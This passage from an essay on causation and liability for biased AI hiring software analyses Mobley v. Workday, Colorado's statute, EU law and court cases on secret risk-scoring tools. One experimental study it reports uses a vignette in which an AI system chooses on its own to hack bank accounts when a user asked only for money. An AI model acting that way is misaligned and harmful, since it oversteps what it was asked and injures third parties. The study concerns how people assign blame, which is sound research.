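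The framework also assumes that a person reviewing a flagged case judges it as well as a person working alone. The résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues makes that doubtful. Marta's recruiter might have picked her file out of an unscored pile, yet confirmed her rejection after seeing a score of 58.

### How lay people assign blame

Jurors' judgements of blame have something in common with the formula. Lagnado and colleagues found that people hold a group member more responsible if their contribution made a difference, or came close to making one, and if it had looked important beforehand. Halpern cites evidence that people also consider how many different ways a contribution could have become decisive, which the formula leaves out.

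Two sets of experiments concern AI. In one, Lima and colleagues ran two surveys of about 200 Americans each, based on real defendants whom the COMPAS software had scored in Florida. Each participant read eight short bail cases, half with a human judge as the agent and half with an AI program. In the first survey the agent advised the judge who decided, and in the second the agent made the decision. Participants then rated statements such as "The (agent) should justify their advice" from −3 to 3. They rated humans higher than AI for having the task, the authority, the skills and the duty to oversee the work, but rated the two about the same for causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation. A program can't pay compensation, so jurors who think this way might help the defendant in a lawsuit. The participants were younger, more educated and more liberal than Americans overall,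 and they rated blame and compensation low for both kinds of agent.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies in Britain and the United States, with 50 people in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a conversation with a user, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the loss and how much blame it deserved. In the second study, when the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, participants blamed the AI (73.7) more than the user (49.7). When the user had ordered the hacking, they blamed the user (86.7) more than the AI (47.4).

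The third study swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did it. Participants rated the person's blame at 86.5 and the AI's at 57.2. Of the studies, this one is the closest to a recruiter acting on a program's recommendation, and its result agrees with Elish's account. However, the hacker knows that he is doing wrong, and Marta's recruiter may not.

In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had developed the AI. Participants assigned the company about as much blame, and as large a share in causing the loss, when it had never run security tests as when it had run them and ignored the results. So ordinary people seem to agree that a developer should not benefit from failing to test. Adding the company had little effect on ratings of the AI but lowered ratings of the user, mainly when the user had asked only for money.

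The last study looked at whether a user is blamed less when the AI's work is divided. The story stayed the same, except that the AI now had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the average rating of how far he caused the loss fell from 50.9 to 25.0, and his blame fell from 49.7 to 28.2, even though he had done exactly the same thing and participants were free to give everyone a high rating. An employer in the manufacturer's position might therefore be blamed less simply by describing its hiring software to a jury as a parser, a ranking model and a scheduling tool, though jurors may reason differently about unintended bias than about theft.

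## Is the company that built the system liable, or the one that used it?

Marta can sue the manufacturer, because it is the employer that turned her down. Suing the developer is harder in the United States, because the federal laws against job discrimination mainly apply to employers, and the developer was not the one hiring. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a California company that sells hiring software.

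### How a software company became a defendant

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages from 2017 onwards and got none of them. One job had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. Another time, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

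Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin relied on that phrase in *Mobley v. Workday*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally carry out themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She dismissed Mobley's argument that Workday was also an employment agency, because employment agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

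Workday's lawyers argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do but doesn't make the agents themselves liable. They also cited *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. Judge Lin found that Workday had raised these arguments too late and that they failed anyway. The statutes forbid employers to discriminate, and they define "employer" to include agents. *Miller* protected individual employees because they have limited resources and their employers can easily correct their conduct. Neither reason applies to Workday.

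She also asked Workday's lawyers about an imaginary vendor that deliberately builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, and sells it to employers who don't know this. The lawyers accepted that an employer would have to know about the rejections to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor can't be liable as an agent, then nobody is, because the vendor has no legal duty and the employers have no intent to discriminate. This seems to me the best argument for the ruling.

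The judge dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday itself discriminated on purpose. He had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but as in *Feeney*, knowledge of an effect does not prove intent. She allowed him to ask to restore the claim if he finds evidence of intent.

### Whose rule did the software apply?

Judge Lin did not mean to make every company liable that supplies software employers use in hiring. If an employer sorts workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not the employer's agent, because it has no part in deciding whom to hire. The same goes for the provider of the email service that delivers the rejections.

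Mobley alleged that Workday's software did more than carry out employers' instructions, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others using machine learning and biased training data. He pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates (settling their applications), and to rejection emails that arrived in the middle of the night. At this stage of a lawsuit a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling established only that Workday would be an agent if its software worked as he described.

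To prove disparate impact, the causal question in the earlier sections, Mobley has to show that the software produced a gap between groups. To establish that Workday is an agent, he has to show that the software took part in deciding who went forward. He could prove one without the other, since a tool might screen applicants entirely by itself and treat every group alike, or it might only apply an employer's own discriminatory rule.

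On this reasoning, the developer in Marta's case looks like an agent, because the manufacturer never asked for either penalty and the software learned both from other firms' decisions. If the manufacturer had told the developer to take off 10 points for any career break, the developer would be much closer to the maker of the spreadsheet, at least for that penalty. The manufacturer chose the cut-off of 70, but that cut-off has no effect without scores.

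Judge Lin accepted fairly thin evidence that Workday's software caused a disparity: the number of Mobley's rejections, their timing, and published research on biased algorithms such as Amazon's abandoned tool. She compared his hundred rejections to a hundred qualified applicants like him all being rejected by one employer. The comparison favors Mobley, because a hundred applicants would have a hundred different résumés, whereas a flaw in his could have counted against him every time. Still, a claimant only has to make the causal link plausible before the court allows him to look for proof.

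### The argument over agency

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the ruling using the common law of agency, the judge-made rules under which an agent acts on behalf of a principal and is subject to the principal's control. An employer can't inspect Workday's model or supervise its work, so Workday could argue that it is an independent contractor, not an agent. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, even if the principal rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, reconfigure them, override individual results or end the contract.

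Chang thinks this argument holds despite two changes that seem to favour Workday, because it rests on the statute and the common law. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to federal agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws, and in January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, but neither change altered the statute's words "any agent".

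I think the argument about control is weaker than Chang suggests. Judge Lin distinguished *Miller* partly because nobody had alleged that Workday's customers tightly controlled its tools, yet Chang needs the customers to have enough control to make Workday their agent. Customers could have enough control for agency without having tight control, but the range between the two is narrow. Workday has a similar difficulty. The more it insists that each customer configures the software, the more it helps establish the control that agency requires, although it also supports its claim that the software merely applies the customers' preferences.

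Under Chang's test, whether a vendor is the employer's agent depends on how much weight its software's output carries in the hiring decision. A vendor whose software rejects people before anyone sees their files is an agent, while one that supplies a database without scores is not. A vendor whose software only makes recommendations is an agent if recruiters almost always follow them. The résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that they often do, so many of these vendors could be agents. But the same vendor could then be an agent for a customer whose hurried recruiters follow the recommendations, and not for a customer whose recruiters review them carefully. An outsider would need each customer's records to know whether the vendor was its agent.

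Chang also treats the quick rejections as confirmation that Workday's software decides by itself. A law journal commentary, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), suggests that the employer may instead have set simple "knockout" criteria, such as a required qualification, which the software applied to Mobley's file. An email at 1:50 a.m. is good evidence that a computer issued the rejection, but not of who wrote the rule it applied.

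### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley's lawyers to notify other people who might join the age claim. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group as people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant meets that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically. One of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job advertisement and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

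People often cite the case as involving 1.1 billion applications. Chang describes them as applications that Workday processed, but "rejected" is the right word, because the order quotes Workday as stating that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the relevant period. The figure counts applications, not how many people an algorithm turned down, and Judge Lin noted that it ignored the conditions for joining the group.

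Workday argued that applicants have too little in common to sue together because its customers use the tools in different ways. The judge replied that if the AI discriminated, the applicants all had to compete on unequal terms. She deferred the question of whether any disparity came from the employers' preferences or from Workday's algorithms.

She also explained what each member would have to show about causation. A person who wants the court to stop a discriminatory practice, and who intends to apply again, need not show that she would have got the job without it, because being denied an equal chance to compete is injury enough. An applicant's qualifications may, however, affect whether she can claim damages at all. On this approach, Marta would not be barred from seeking an order to remove her penalties just because neither passes the but-for test.

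Workday has since tried to have the age claim thrown out. HR Dive reported in early 2026 that Judge Lin had again rejected the argument that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Her ruling of 22 June 2026 concerned claims under California's employment discrimination law that several claimants had added to the suit. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she let those claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters in California. She also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable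 for its own part in activities that the law regulates.

Direct liability matters to anyone in Marta's position because it removes the need to prove a case against each employer first. In 2024 the judge dismissed Mobley's claim under California law that Workday had helped its customers to discriminate, because he had not identified any employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew of it. The June ruling struck out one new theory, that Workday was liable as an ordinary employer because it used its tools to hire its own staff, but only because the claimants had not asked permission to add it.

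### What remains to be proved

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to deny the claimants' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings.

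Workday now disputes the causal link on several grounds. It calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. Its three contested features came from two companies that trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to use them. It argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It adds that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is accurate, the claimants' case has a serious gap.

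Another of Workday's arguments is much weaker. Workday says that the claimants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a contested feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But the claimants are suing because employers turned them down, so their statements would describe rejections in both groups whatever the software did. The statements can't show whether rejections were more common among older applicants where the feature was on. To find out, an auditor would need to compare the two groups using the records of everyone who applied, including those who succeeded.

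### Dividing fault in Colorado

Colorado has answered by statute some of the questions that Judge Lin had to settle by interpretation. *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas that include employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Section 6-1-1707 provides that either the developer or the deployer may be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, so a claimant there does not have to argue about the meaning of "agent".

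The section applies only if the software "materially influenced" the decision. The output must carry more than trivial weight in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending people or by otherwise meaningfully altering how somebody makes the decision. The manufacturer's use of Marta's score clearly qualifies, and having a recruiter confirm the rejection would not change that. Showing that the old recruiters would have rejected her too probably wouldn't help the companies, because the software still altered how the manufacturer decided. The test is therefore easier to meet than the but-for test. The act excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning, so Judge Lin's example is now in effect part of Colorado law.

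A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Any one of these satisfies the condition. A developer whose manual forbids automatic rejection can still be liable if its advertisements promise that feature. If both conditions are met, the court divides fault between the companies by their "relative fault for the violation".

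Suppose that Marta wins $60,000, and consider two sets of findings by her auditor:

- The two penalties were already in the software when the developer delivered it, and the developer had never compared scores by sex. The manufacturer followed the manual but never compared its pass rates either. A court might put 75% of the fault on the developer, which would owe $45,000, and leave the manufacturer with $15,000.
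- The version that the developer delivered contains neither penalty. Both appeared after the manufacturer retrained the software on its own hiring records, using a feature that the developer sells for that purpose. The court might now reverse the shares. The developer would still be a party, because retraining was a use it had marketed, and its fault would be that it sold the feature without any check for bias.

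An auditor could establish either set of facts by rerunning the two versions, if somebody had kept them. The findings would show which company introduced the penalties, and so which one should bear most of the fault, but they couldn't establish the figure of 75%. The formal degrees of responsibility don't help much either, because they depend on how an analyst groups the facts, and the act does not define fault. A company can be liable for disparate impact without having been careless or ill-intentioned, so a court may have to compare the fault of two companies whose liability did not depend on fault.

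The limit on intended uses can matter more than the auditor's findings. In the first set of facts, suppose the manual, the advertisements and the contract had all described the score as a way to decide which files to read first, and the manufacturer had decided on its own to make it an automatic cut-off. The developer would owe nothing under this section, even though the penalties would be the same size and have the same effect on Marta. The act does not make clear whether the manufacturer would then owe all $60,000 or only its own share.

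It also matters whether Marta can collect the full sum from one company, which depends on other Colorado law. The section's heading includes the words "no joint and several liability", which suggests that she can't, but its text provides only that the section does not create such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". If the developer went bankrupt after the first set of findings, Marta would get $15,000 if each company owes only its share and $60,000 if the manufacturer is liable for everything.

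Software suppliers and their customers often agree that one will reimburse the other for damages. The act also voids such a clause where it covers a company's own acts or omissions that break Colorado's discrimination laws, so the manufacturer would have to pay its $15,000 even if the developer had promised to cover it. An exception protects a developer whose customer used the software in a way the developer had not provided for, as long as the developer supplied the documentation the act requires. Companies may still buy insurance.

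Chang answers the complaint that liability would cripple software vendors partly by arguing that vendors and employers can divide the risk by contract, whichever of them the law makes liable at first. Under this rule, they largely can't do that in Colorado, at least for claims under state law. The rule preserves each company's reason to find and fix its own faults, but the companies will have to argue in court about causes that a contract might have made irrelevant.

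The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the notices that rejected applicants receive and on their right to human review. He may also clarify "materially influence" with presumptions and examples. If he adopted a presumption that a score with a cut-off always materially influences the decision, claimants like Marta would have one less causal dispute, but this would not affect how a court divides the fault.

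### The employer's liability in Europe

If the manufacturer were in the European Union, Marta would sue it, and blaming the software would be a weak defense. EU directives require member states to forbid discrimination in recruitment, including in selection criteria. In *Dekker*, the case about the pregnant applicant, the Court of Justice held that an employer's civil liability can't depend on proof of fault. So an employer that bought biased software in good faith is as liable as one that knew about the bias, although it can still try to justify indirect discrimination.

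Causation does affect the amount of compensation. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), which concerned a job advertisement addressed only to women, the Court of Justice accepted a German cap of three months' pay only for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination, and it required the employer to prove this. The manufacturer would therefore still be liable to Marta if it could show that better engineers had applied, but it might pay her less.

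The directives have no equivalent of the American phrase "any agent", so a claim against the developer would have to rest on national law. The EU's AI Act does give developers duties, and it classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. The developer, which the act calls the provider, must examine its training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. It must also document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The company using the system, or deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell applicants about its use. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so the manufacturer that retrained its software in the Colorado example might become the provider in Europe.

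These duties for hiring software were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Regulators will enforce them mainly through fines, and the act gives Marta no right to damages. A breach might still help her or the manufacturer show in a national court that the developer had been careless.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, and it explicitly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. According to its preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability. Marta was denied an interview, so the directive would give her a claim against the developer only if the rejection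 had also caused a medically recognised psychological injury. She would then have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

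## Can people who were harmed obtain the causal evidence?

Suppose Marta's rejection email gives no reason. She may not even know that software scored her. A table of applicants with their sex and results would be enough to show that the cut-off excludes more women. She needs a working copy of the software as it was on the day she applied to show that the two penalties kept her from getting an interview, and she also needs the training records to show where the penalties came from. The manufacturer and the developer hold all of this, and neither has much reason to share it.

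### Three challenges to secret software

The judgments don't support Binkyte and colleagues' account of the three cases they use to illustrate the problem. In the paper's account, all three men alleged that a program was biased and asked to have it reverse-engineered, which proved impractical. In fact, only one of the men asked to see inside a program, and he won without alleging bias.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. The developer, Northpointe, treats the weight of each factor as a trade secret. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, not for the code. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a score without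 seeing how it was calculated, that the score was based on his membership in a group, and that it took his gender into account.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected Loomis's challenge to the use of a risk score in his sentencing. The court reasoned that he could at least check the score's inputs, because the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could also argue that the score was wrong. And the sentencing judge had later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

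None of this told Loomis how much 12 arrests had raised his score. He also believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. These are different causal claims, and nobody in the courtroom could determine which was true. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate and was acceptable either way. It had earlier refused Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson noted that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

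The sentencing judge's statement is weak but-for evidence because it came from the person whose decision was being challenged. Marta's recruiter could say just as sincerely that she would have rejected Marta anyway. The practical result of *Loomis* was that any Wisconsin sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now include written warnings to the judge, among them that the developer has kept the weights secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores are fair to minorities.

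Corey Pickett's lawyers asked for much more, including the source code of a DNA analysis program and the records of its development, testing and known faults. Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had fled. The samples from the gun were unsuitable for ordinary DNA analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to a company whose program, TrueAllele, estimates how likely it is that a particular person contributed to a mixed sample. The program linked Pickett to the gun and the mask. His lawyers requested the code and records before cross-examining the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, at a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough to use.

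The trial judge refused, but the appeal judges reversed him in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2021). They ordered disclosure under a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A defendant must show a particular need for the code, and the judge must consider four things:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert
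- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
- anything else particular to the case

The often-quoted estimate that reviewing TrueAllele would take eight and a half years came from Perlin, the prosecution's own witness, though Binkyte and colleagues attribute it to independent experts. He reckoned that a person could read ten lines of the program an hour, so its roughly 170,000 lines would take 17,000 hours. He was arguing that the defence did not need the code, but the judges concluded the opposite. If reading alone would take that long, letting an expert look at the code and take notes by hand was not real access, and Pickett's expert had to be able to run and test it.

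The judges also did not rely on general assurances about the program's reliability, contrary to what Binkyte and colleagues say. They found that Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it, and that none of the courts that had accepted the program had examined the code. They also cited faults in similar software, including a program New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions, which left some DNA locations out of its calculation without telling the user. Their other example, a rival program called STRmix, is less convincing because, as the judges acknowledged, testing rather than reading the code first revealed its errors. STRmix (2021) also complained that some of what the supporting briefs said about it was incorrect.

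Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. The prison service assessed his psychopathy and his risk of reoffending with five psychological and statistical tools that had been developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people. According to vLex's *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015), he asked for an injunction and a declaration, arguing that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

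The trial judge temporarily barred the prison service from using the tools' results on Ewert. Law360 Canada's *Constitutional Issues* reports that the Federal Court of Appeal then ruled against him because he had not proved that the tools gave inaccurate results for Indigenous prisoners. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges restored part of his victory. A statute required the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. The service had known for years that the tools might be culturally biased and could have checked, but had not. It had therefore broken the law, whether or not the tools were inaccurate.

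This is the most useful of the three rulings for someone without evidence, because the failure to test the tools was itself the breach. But the ruling did not establish what the tools had done to Ewert. His constitutional claims failed because he could not show that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, and he received only a declaration. The court's plain-language summary, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), notes that he would have had to bring a separate challenge to overturn any particular decision about him.

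### Protecting trade secrets

Pickett's strongest argument was that his liberty was at stake, and Marta could not make that argument in a civil suit. She could still use part of the ruling, because the judges pointed out that American courts routinely order companies to disclose source code in civil cases. But a civil claimant normally gets documents only after a judge has accepted that her claim is plausible, so she has to show this without the documents.

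The terms of a protective order can decide whether access is useful. TrueAllele's owner first offered Pickett's expert a supervised and filmed visit, with handwritten notes that the expert would have to surrender and an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. The prosecution also wanted the defence to buy $3 million of liability insurance. Pickett's lawyers proposed a stand-alone computer on which the expert could run software and copy short extracts for a report. Under their proposal, everything would be filed under seal, and nobody with an interest in a competing product could take part. The appeal judges left the details to the trial judge, but they considered the penalty contrary to normal practice and noted that courts can already punish people who break an order.

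Marta needs an auditor to test the hiring software more than she needs its source code. The judges in Pickett's case wanted the code examined partly because TrueAllele's results have no true value to compare them with, whereas a laboratory can check a breathalyser against a blood test. Testing for bias doesn't require a true value, because an auditor can compare the scores for Marta's file with and without the career break. The source code would add little, since the penalties are in the numbers the model learned from past hiring decisions, not in code that anyone wrote. The developer could therefore keep the code and the model on its own machines and let an auditor submit files and read the scores. Enough queries would allow someone to build an imitation of the model, so a court might cap the number.

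A neutral auditor could run the tests, so the claimant never sees anything secret. This appeals to companies, but whoever chooses the tests can determine the result. For example, an auditor who changed only Marta's name would find no effect. The judges in *Pickett* thought an expert working for someone in the defendant's position should do the evaluation. To satisfy both concerns, Marta's expert could specify the altered files and a neutral person could run them.

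### What European law lets a rejected applicant ask for

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts significant decisions that computers make without human involvement. People subject to such decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened this right somewhat.

In the SCHUFA case (2023), a German lender turned a woman down after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the lender would have no information to give and the agency would have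 no duty to give any. Under this ruling, Marta could question the developer directly, but she would first have to answer a causal question by showing how heavily the manufacturer's recruiters relied on its scores.

In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025), a phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two interests.

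An answer of that kind is causal information, because it states a counterfactual about the software, but it can be true and still omit something important. If the developer varied one item at a time, it could truthfully tell Marta that no single change would have got her the interview, without telling her that the two penalties together kept her out. Because the right covers only her own data, she would also learn nothing about other applicants. She could not discover from the answer that fewer women than men reach 70, or why the model learned to penalise her society.

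Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions that rely on most kinds of high-risk system, including hiring software, and that significantly affect someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the privacy rules, it applies even when a person takes a real part in the decision. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision". The manufacturer could arguably satisfy this by telling Marta that the software scored her 58, that the cut-off was 70 and that a recruiter confirmed the result. Marta would then know how the manufacturer used her score but not why the software gave it to her, which the manufacturer may not know either. Colorado's notices to rejected applicants raise the same question of how much detail a company must give.

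In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that could weaken the privacy right. One would let a company refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting her data. The manufacturer might argue that gathering evidence for a lawsuit is such a purpose. Companies cannot currently refuse a request on that ground, because the Court held in 2023 that a patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even though he was considering a claim against his dentist. A parallel proposal to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems left the wording of Article 86 unchanged, but until those duties apply, a deployer may have little documentation to base an explanation on.

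An employer's refusal to disclose information can sometimes help a claimant. In *Meister* (2012), a company twice rejected a Russian-born engineer without an interview and would not say whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that she had no right to know, but that a national court could consider a complete refusal of information when deciding whether to shift the burden of proof to the employer.

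### The presumption that the EU abandoned

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue for harm caused by AI systems under national rules on fault. It gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. The proposal had two main parts:

- A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. The claimant first had to ask the company and then present enough facts to make her claim plausible. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care, unless it proved otherwise.
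- A court would presume a causal link between the company's fault and the system's output. The claimant had to establish the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and show that the output led to her harm. The company could rebut the presumption.

If Marta had proved that the developer never examined its training data for bias, a check that the AI Act will require, a court could have presumed that this failure caused her low score. The developer, which has the model and the data, would then have had to show that the score would have been just as low if it had checked.

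Marta would still have had to prove a good deal under the proposal. The presumption covered the causal chain only as far as the system's output, so she would have had to prove that the score of 58 led to the rejection. She would also have had to prove the developer's fault, unless it had defied a disclosure order. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied if the company showed that she could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove the link. The proposal would have added little to her claim against the manufacturer, because employers in the EU are liable for discrimination regardless of fault. It would have helped mainly with claims against developers, whom the discrimination directives do not clearly cover.

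The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it. The revised Product Liability Directive contains similar rules on disclosure and presumptions, but people cannot claim under it for discrimination alone.

### What investigators lacked

Public authorities have stronger powers than Marta. US agencies can compel a company to hand over data before anyone has proved anything. Yet Chien and colleagues, who studied 15 American enforcement actions, report that investigators often work with incomplete records. Some companies document their systems poorly, and others strategically withhold material. People affected by an algorithm may not know that it exists, and so may not complain.

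Data about protected characteristics can be missing too. Black and Hispanic customers accused the insurer Allstate of using credit scoring that led to higher premiums for minorities. When the case settled in 2007, Allstate had no record of its policyholders' race, so it could not notify the people the settlement was meant to cover. In its settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements, Meta agreed to measure disparities using estimated race. The method combines census figures on surnames with the make-up of a person's neighbourhood:

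P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst calculates the right-hand side for each race and scales the results to add up to 1.

Estimates like this can understate a disparity. Suppose that 40% of one group and 28% of another pass a test, the groups are equally large, and the method wrongly assigns a fifth of each group to the other. If these errors are unrelated to who passes, the analyst will measure pass rates of 37.6% and 30.4%, a gap of 7.2 points instead of 12. If the errors are related to the result, the measured gap could be too large. In employment cases the missing characteristic may be age, a problem that Workday says undermines the claimants' expert evidence against it.

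Mortgages are different because a federal law requires lenders to report data on applicants. In a class action accusing Navy Federal Credit Union of racial discrimination, the claimants could cite a regulator's research on credit unions, which used this public data. They had evidence of a disparity before they saw any internal documents, but they could not determine its cause from the public data.

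After customers complained that the Apple Card's credit decisions favoured men, New York's financial regulator examined the bank's lending policy and statistical model. In this case, by contrast, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision on each person who had complained, such as income, debt and missed payments. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination. Good records can show that a company followed the law or that it broke it, so an honest company has a reason to keep them. However, they do not prove that a decision was fair, because a factor such as debt can also be a proxy for sex.

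The AI Act gives European equality bodies a comparable advantage over individuals. They can request the documentation that the act requires for high-risk systems and, if the documentation is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. For an applicant who can't afford experts, a complaint to an equality body may be the most realistic way to get the system tested.

### Getting causal evidence admitted

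Even an expert with full access may not be allowed to testify before the jury. In US federal courts, the judge must first apply the *Daubert* test, named after a 1993 case, and decide whether the expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and properly applied to the facts. Judges consider whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate and whether specialists accept it. Since December 2023, the federal rule has stated expressly that the party offering the expert must show that her evidence more likely than not meets the standard. Some state courts use the older *Frye* test, based on general acceptance in the relevant field, as New Jersey's criminal courts did when they decided *Pickett*.

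A rerun of Marta's file should pass either test easily. The auditor changes one entry, the score rises by 10 points, and the developer's expert can repeat the experiment. For language models that give varying answers to the same question, the auditor would have to repeat each run and report the variation.

Dividing a gap among its causes is more vulnerable to challenge, because the result depends on a causal graph that someone has to justify. Binkytė and colleagues found that reversing one arrow between race and age changed the sign of an indirect effect in the Florida COMPAS data. An opposing lawyer would attack the choice of graph first. The judge might exclude the analysis or let both sides' experts explain their graphs to the jury. An expert who reports how her result changes under several plausible graphs is in a stronger position than one who defends a single graph, even if her conclusion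 is less dramatic.

A court may also exclude an expert who relies on studies of other systems. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician's experts blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals that had caused tumours in infant mice injected with huge doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their testimony because the gap between the data and the opinion was too great. The same objection would apply if an expert testified that Marta's software must be biased because published audits found bias in other models.

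In *Pickett*, the judges applied the *Frye* test and held that acceptance among DNA specialists did not show that TrueAllele worked as intended, because the program combined genetics with software engineering. Causal evidence about hiring also involves several fields. A statistician can vouch for the method of dividing a gap, but she has no special knowledge of why women take more career breaks. The claimant may therefore need a labour economist too, which makes the case more expensive.

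These tests apply only where the rules of evidence do, and those rules do not govern sentencing, so the judges did not consider Loomis's argument that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test. A score can therefore influence a prison sentence without meeting the standard that an expert would have to meet to criticise it at a trial. Much of continental Europe has no comparable barrier, and the judge, who often appoints the expert, decides how much weight the evidence deserves.

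### The records a company would have to keep

Access doesn't help if the records no longer exist. Chien and colleagues list the minimum set of records needed for an audit as an open research question. The earlier sections suggest what that set would contain for software like Marta's.

| Record | What it allows someone to establish | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Each applicant's file exactly as the software received it, with the score, the date and the outcome | Whether groups fared differently, and whether a rerun reproduces the original score | Deployer, sometimes the developer |
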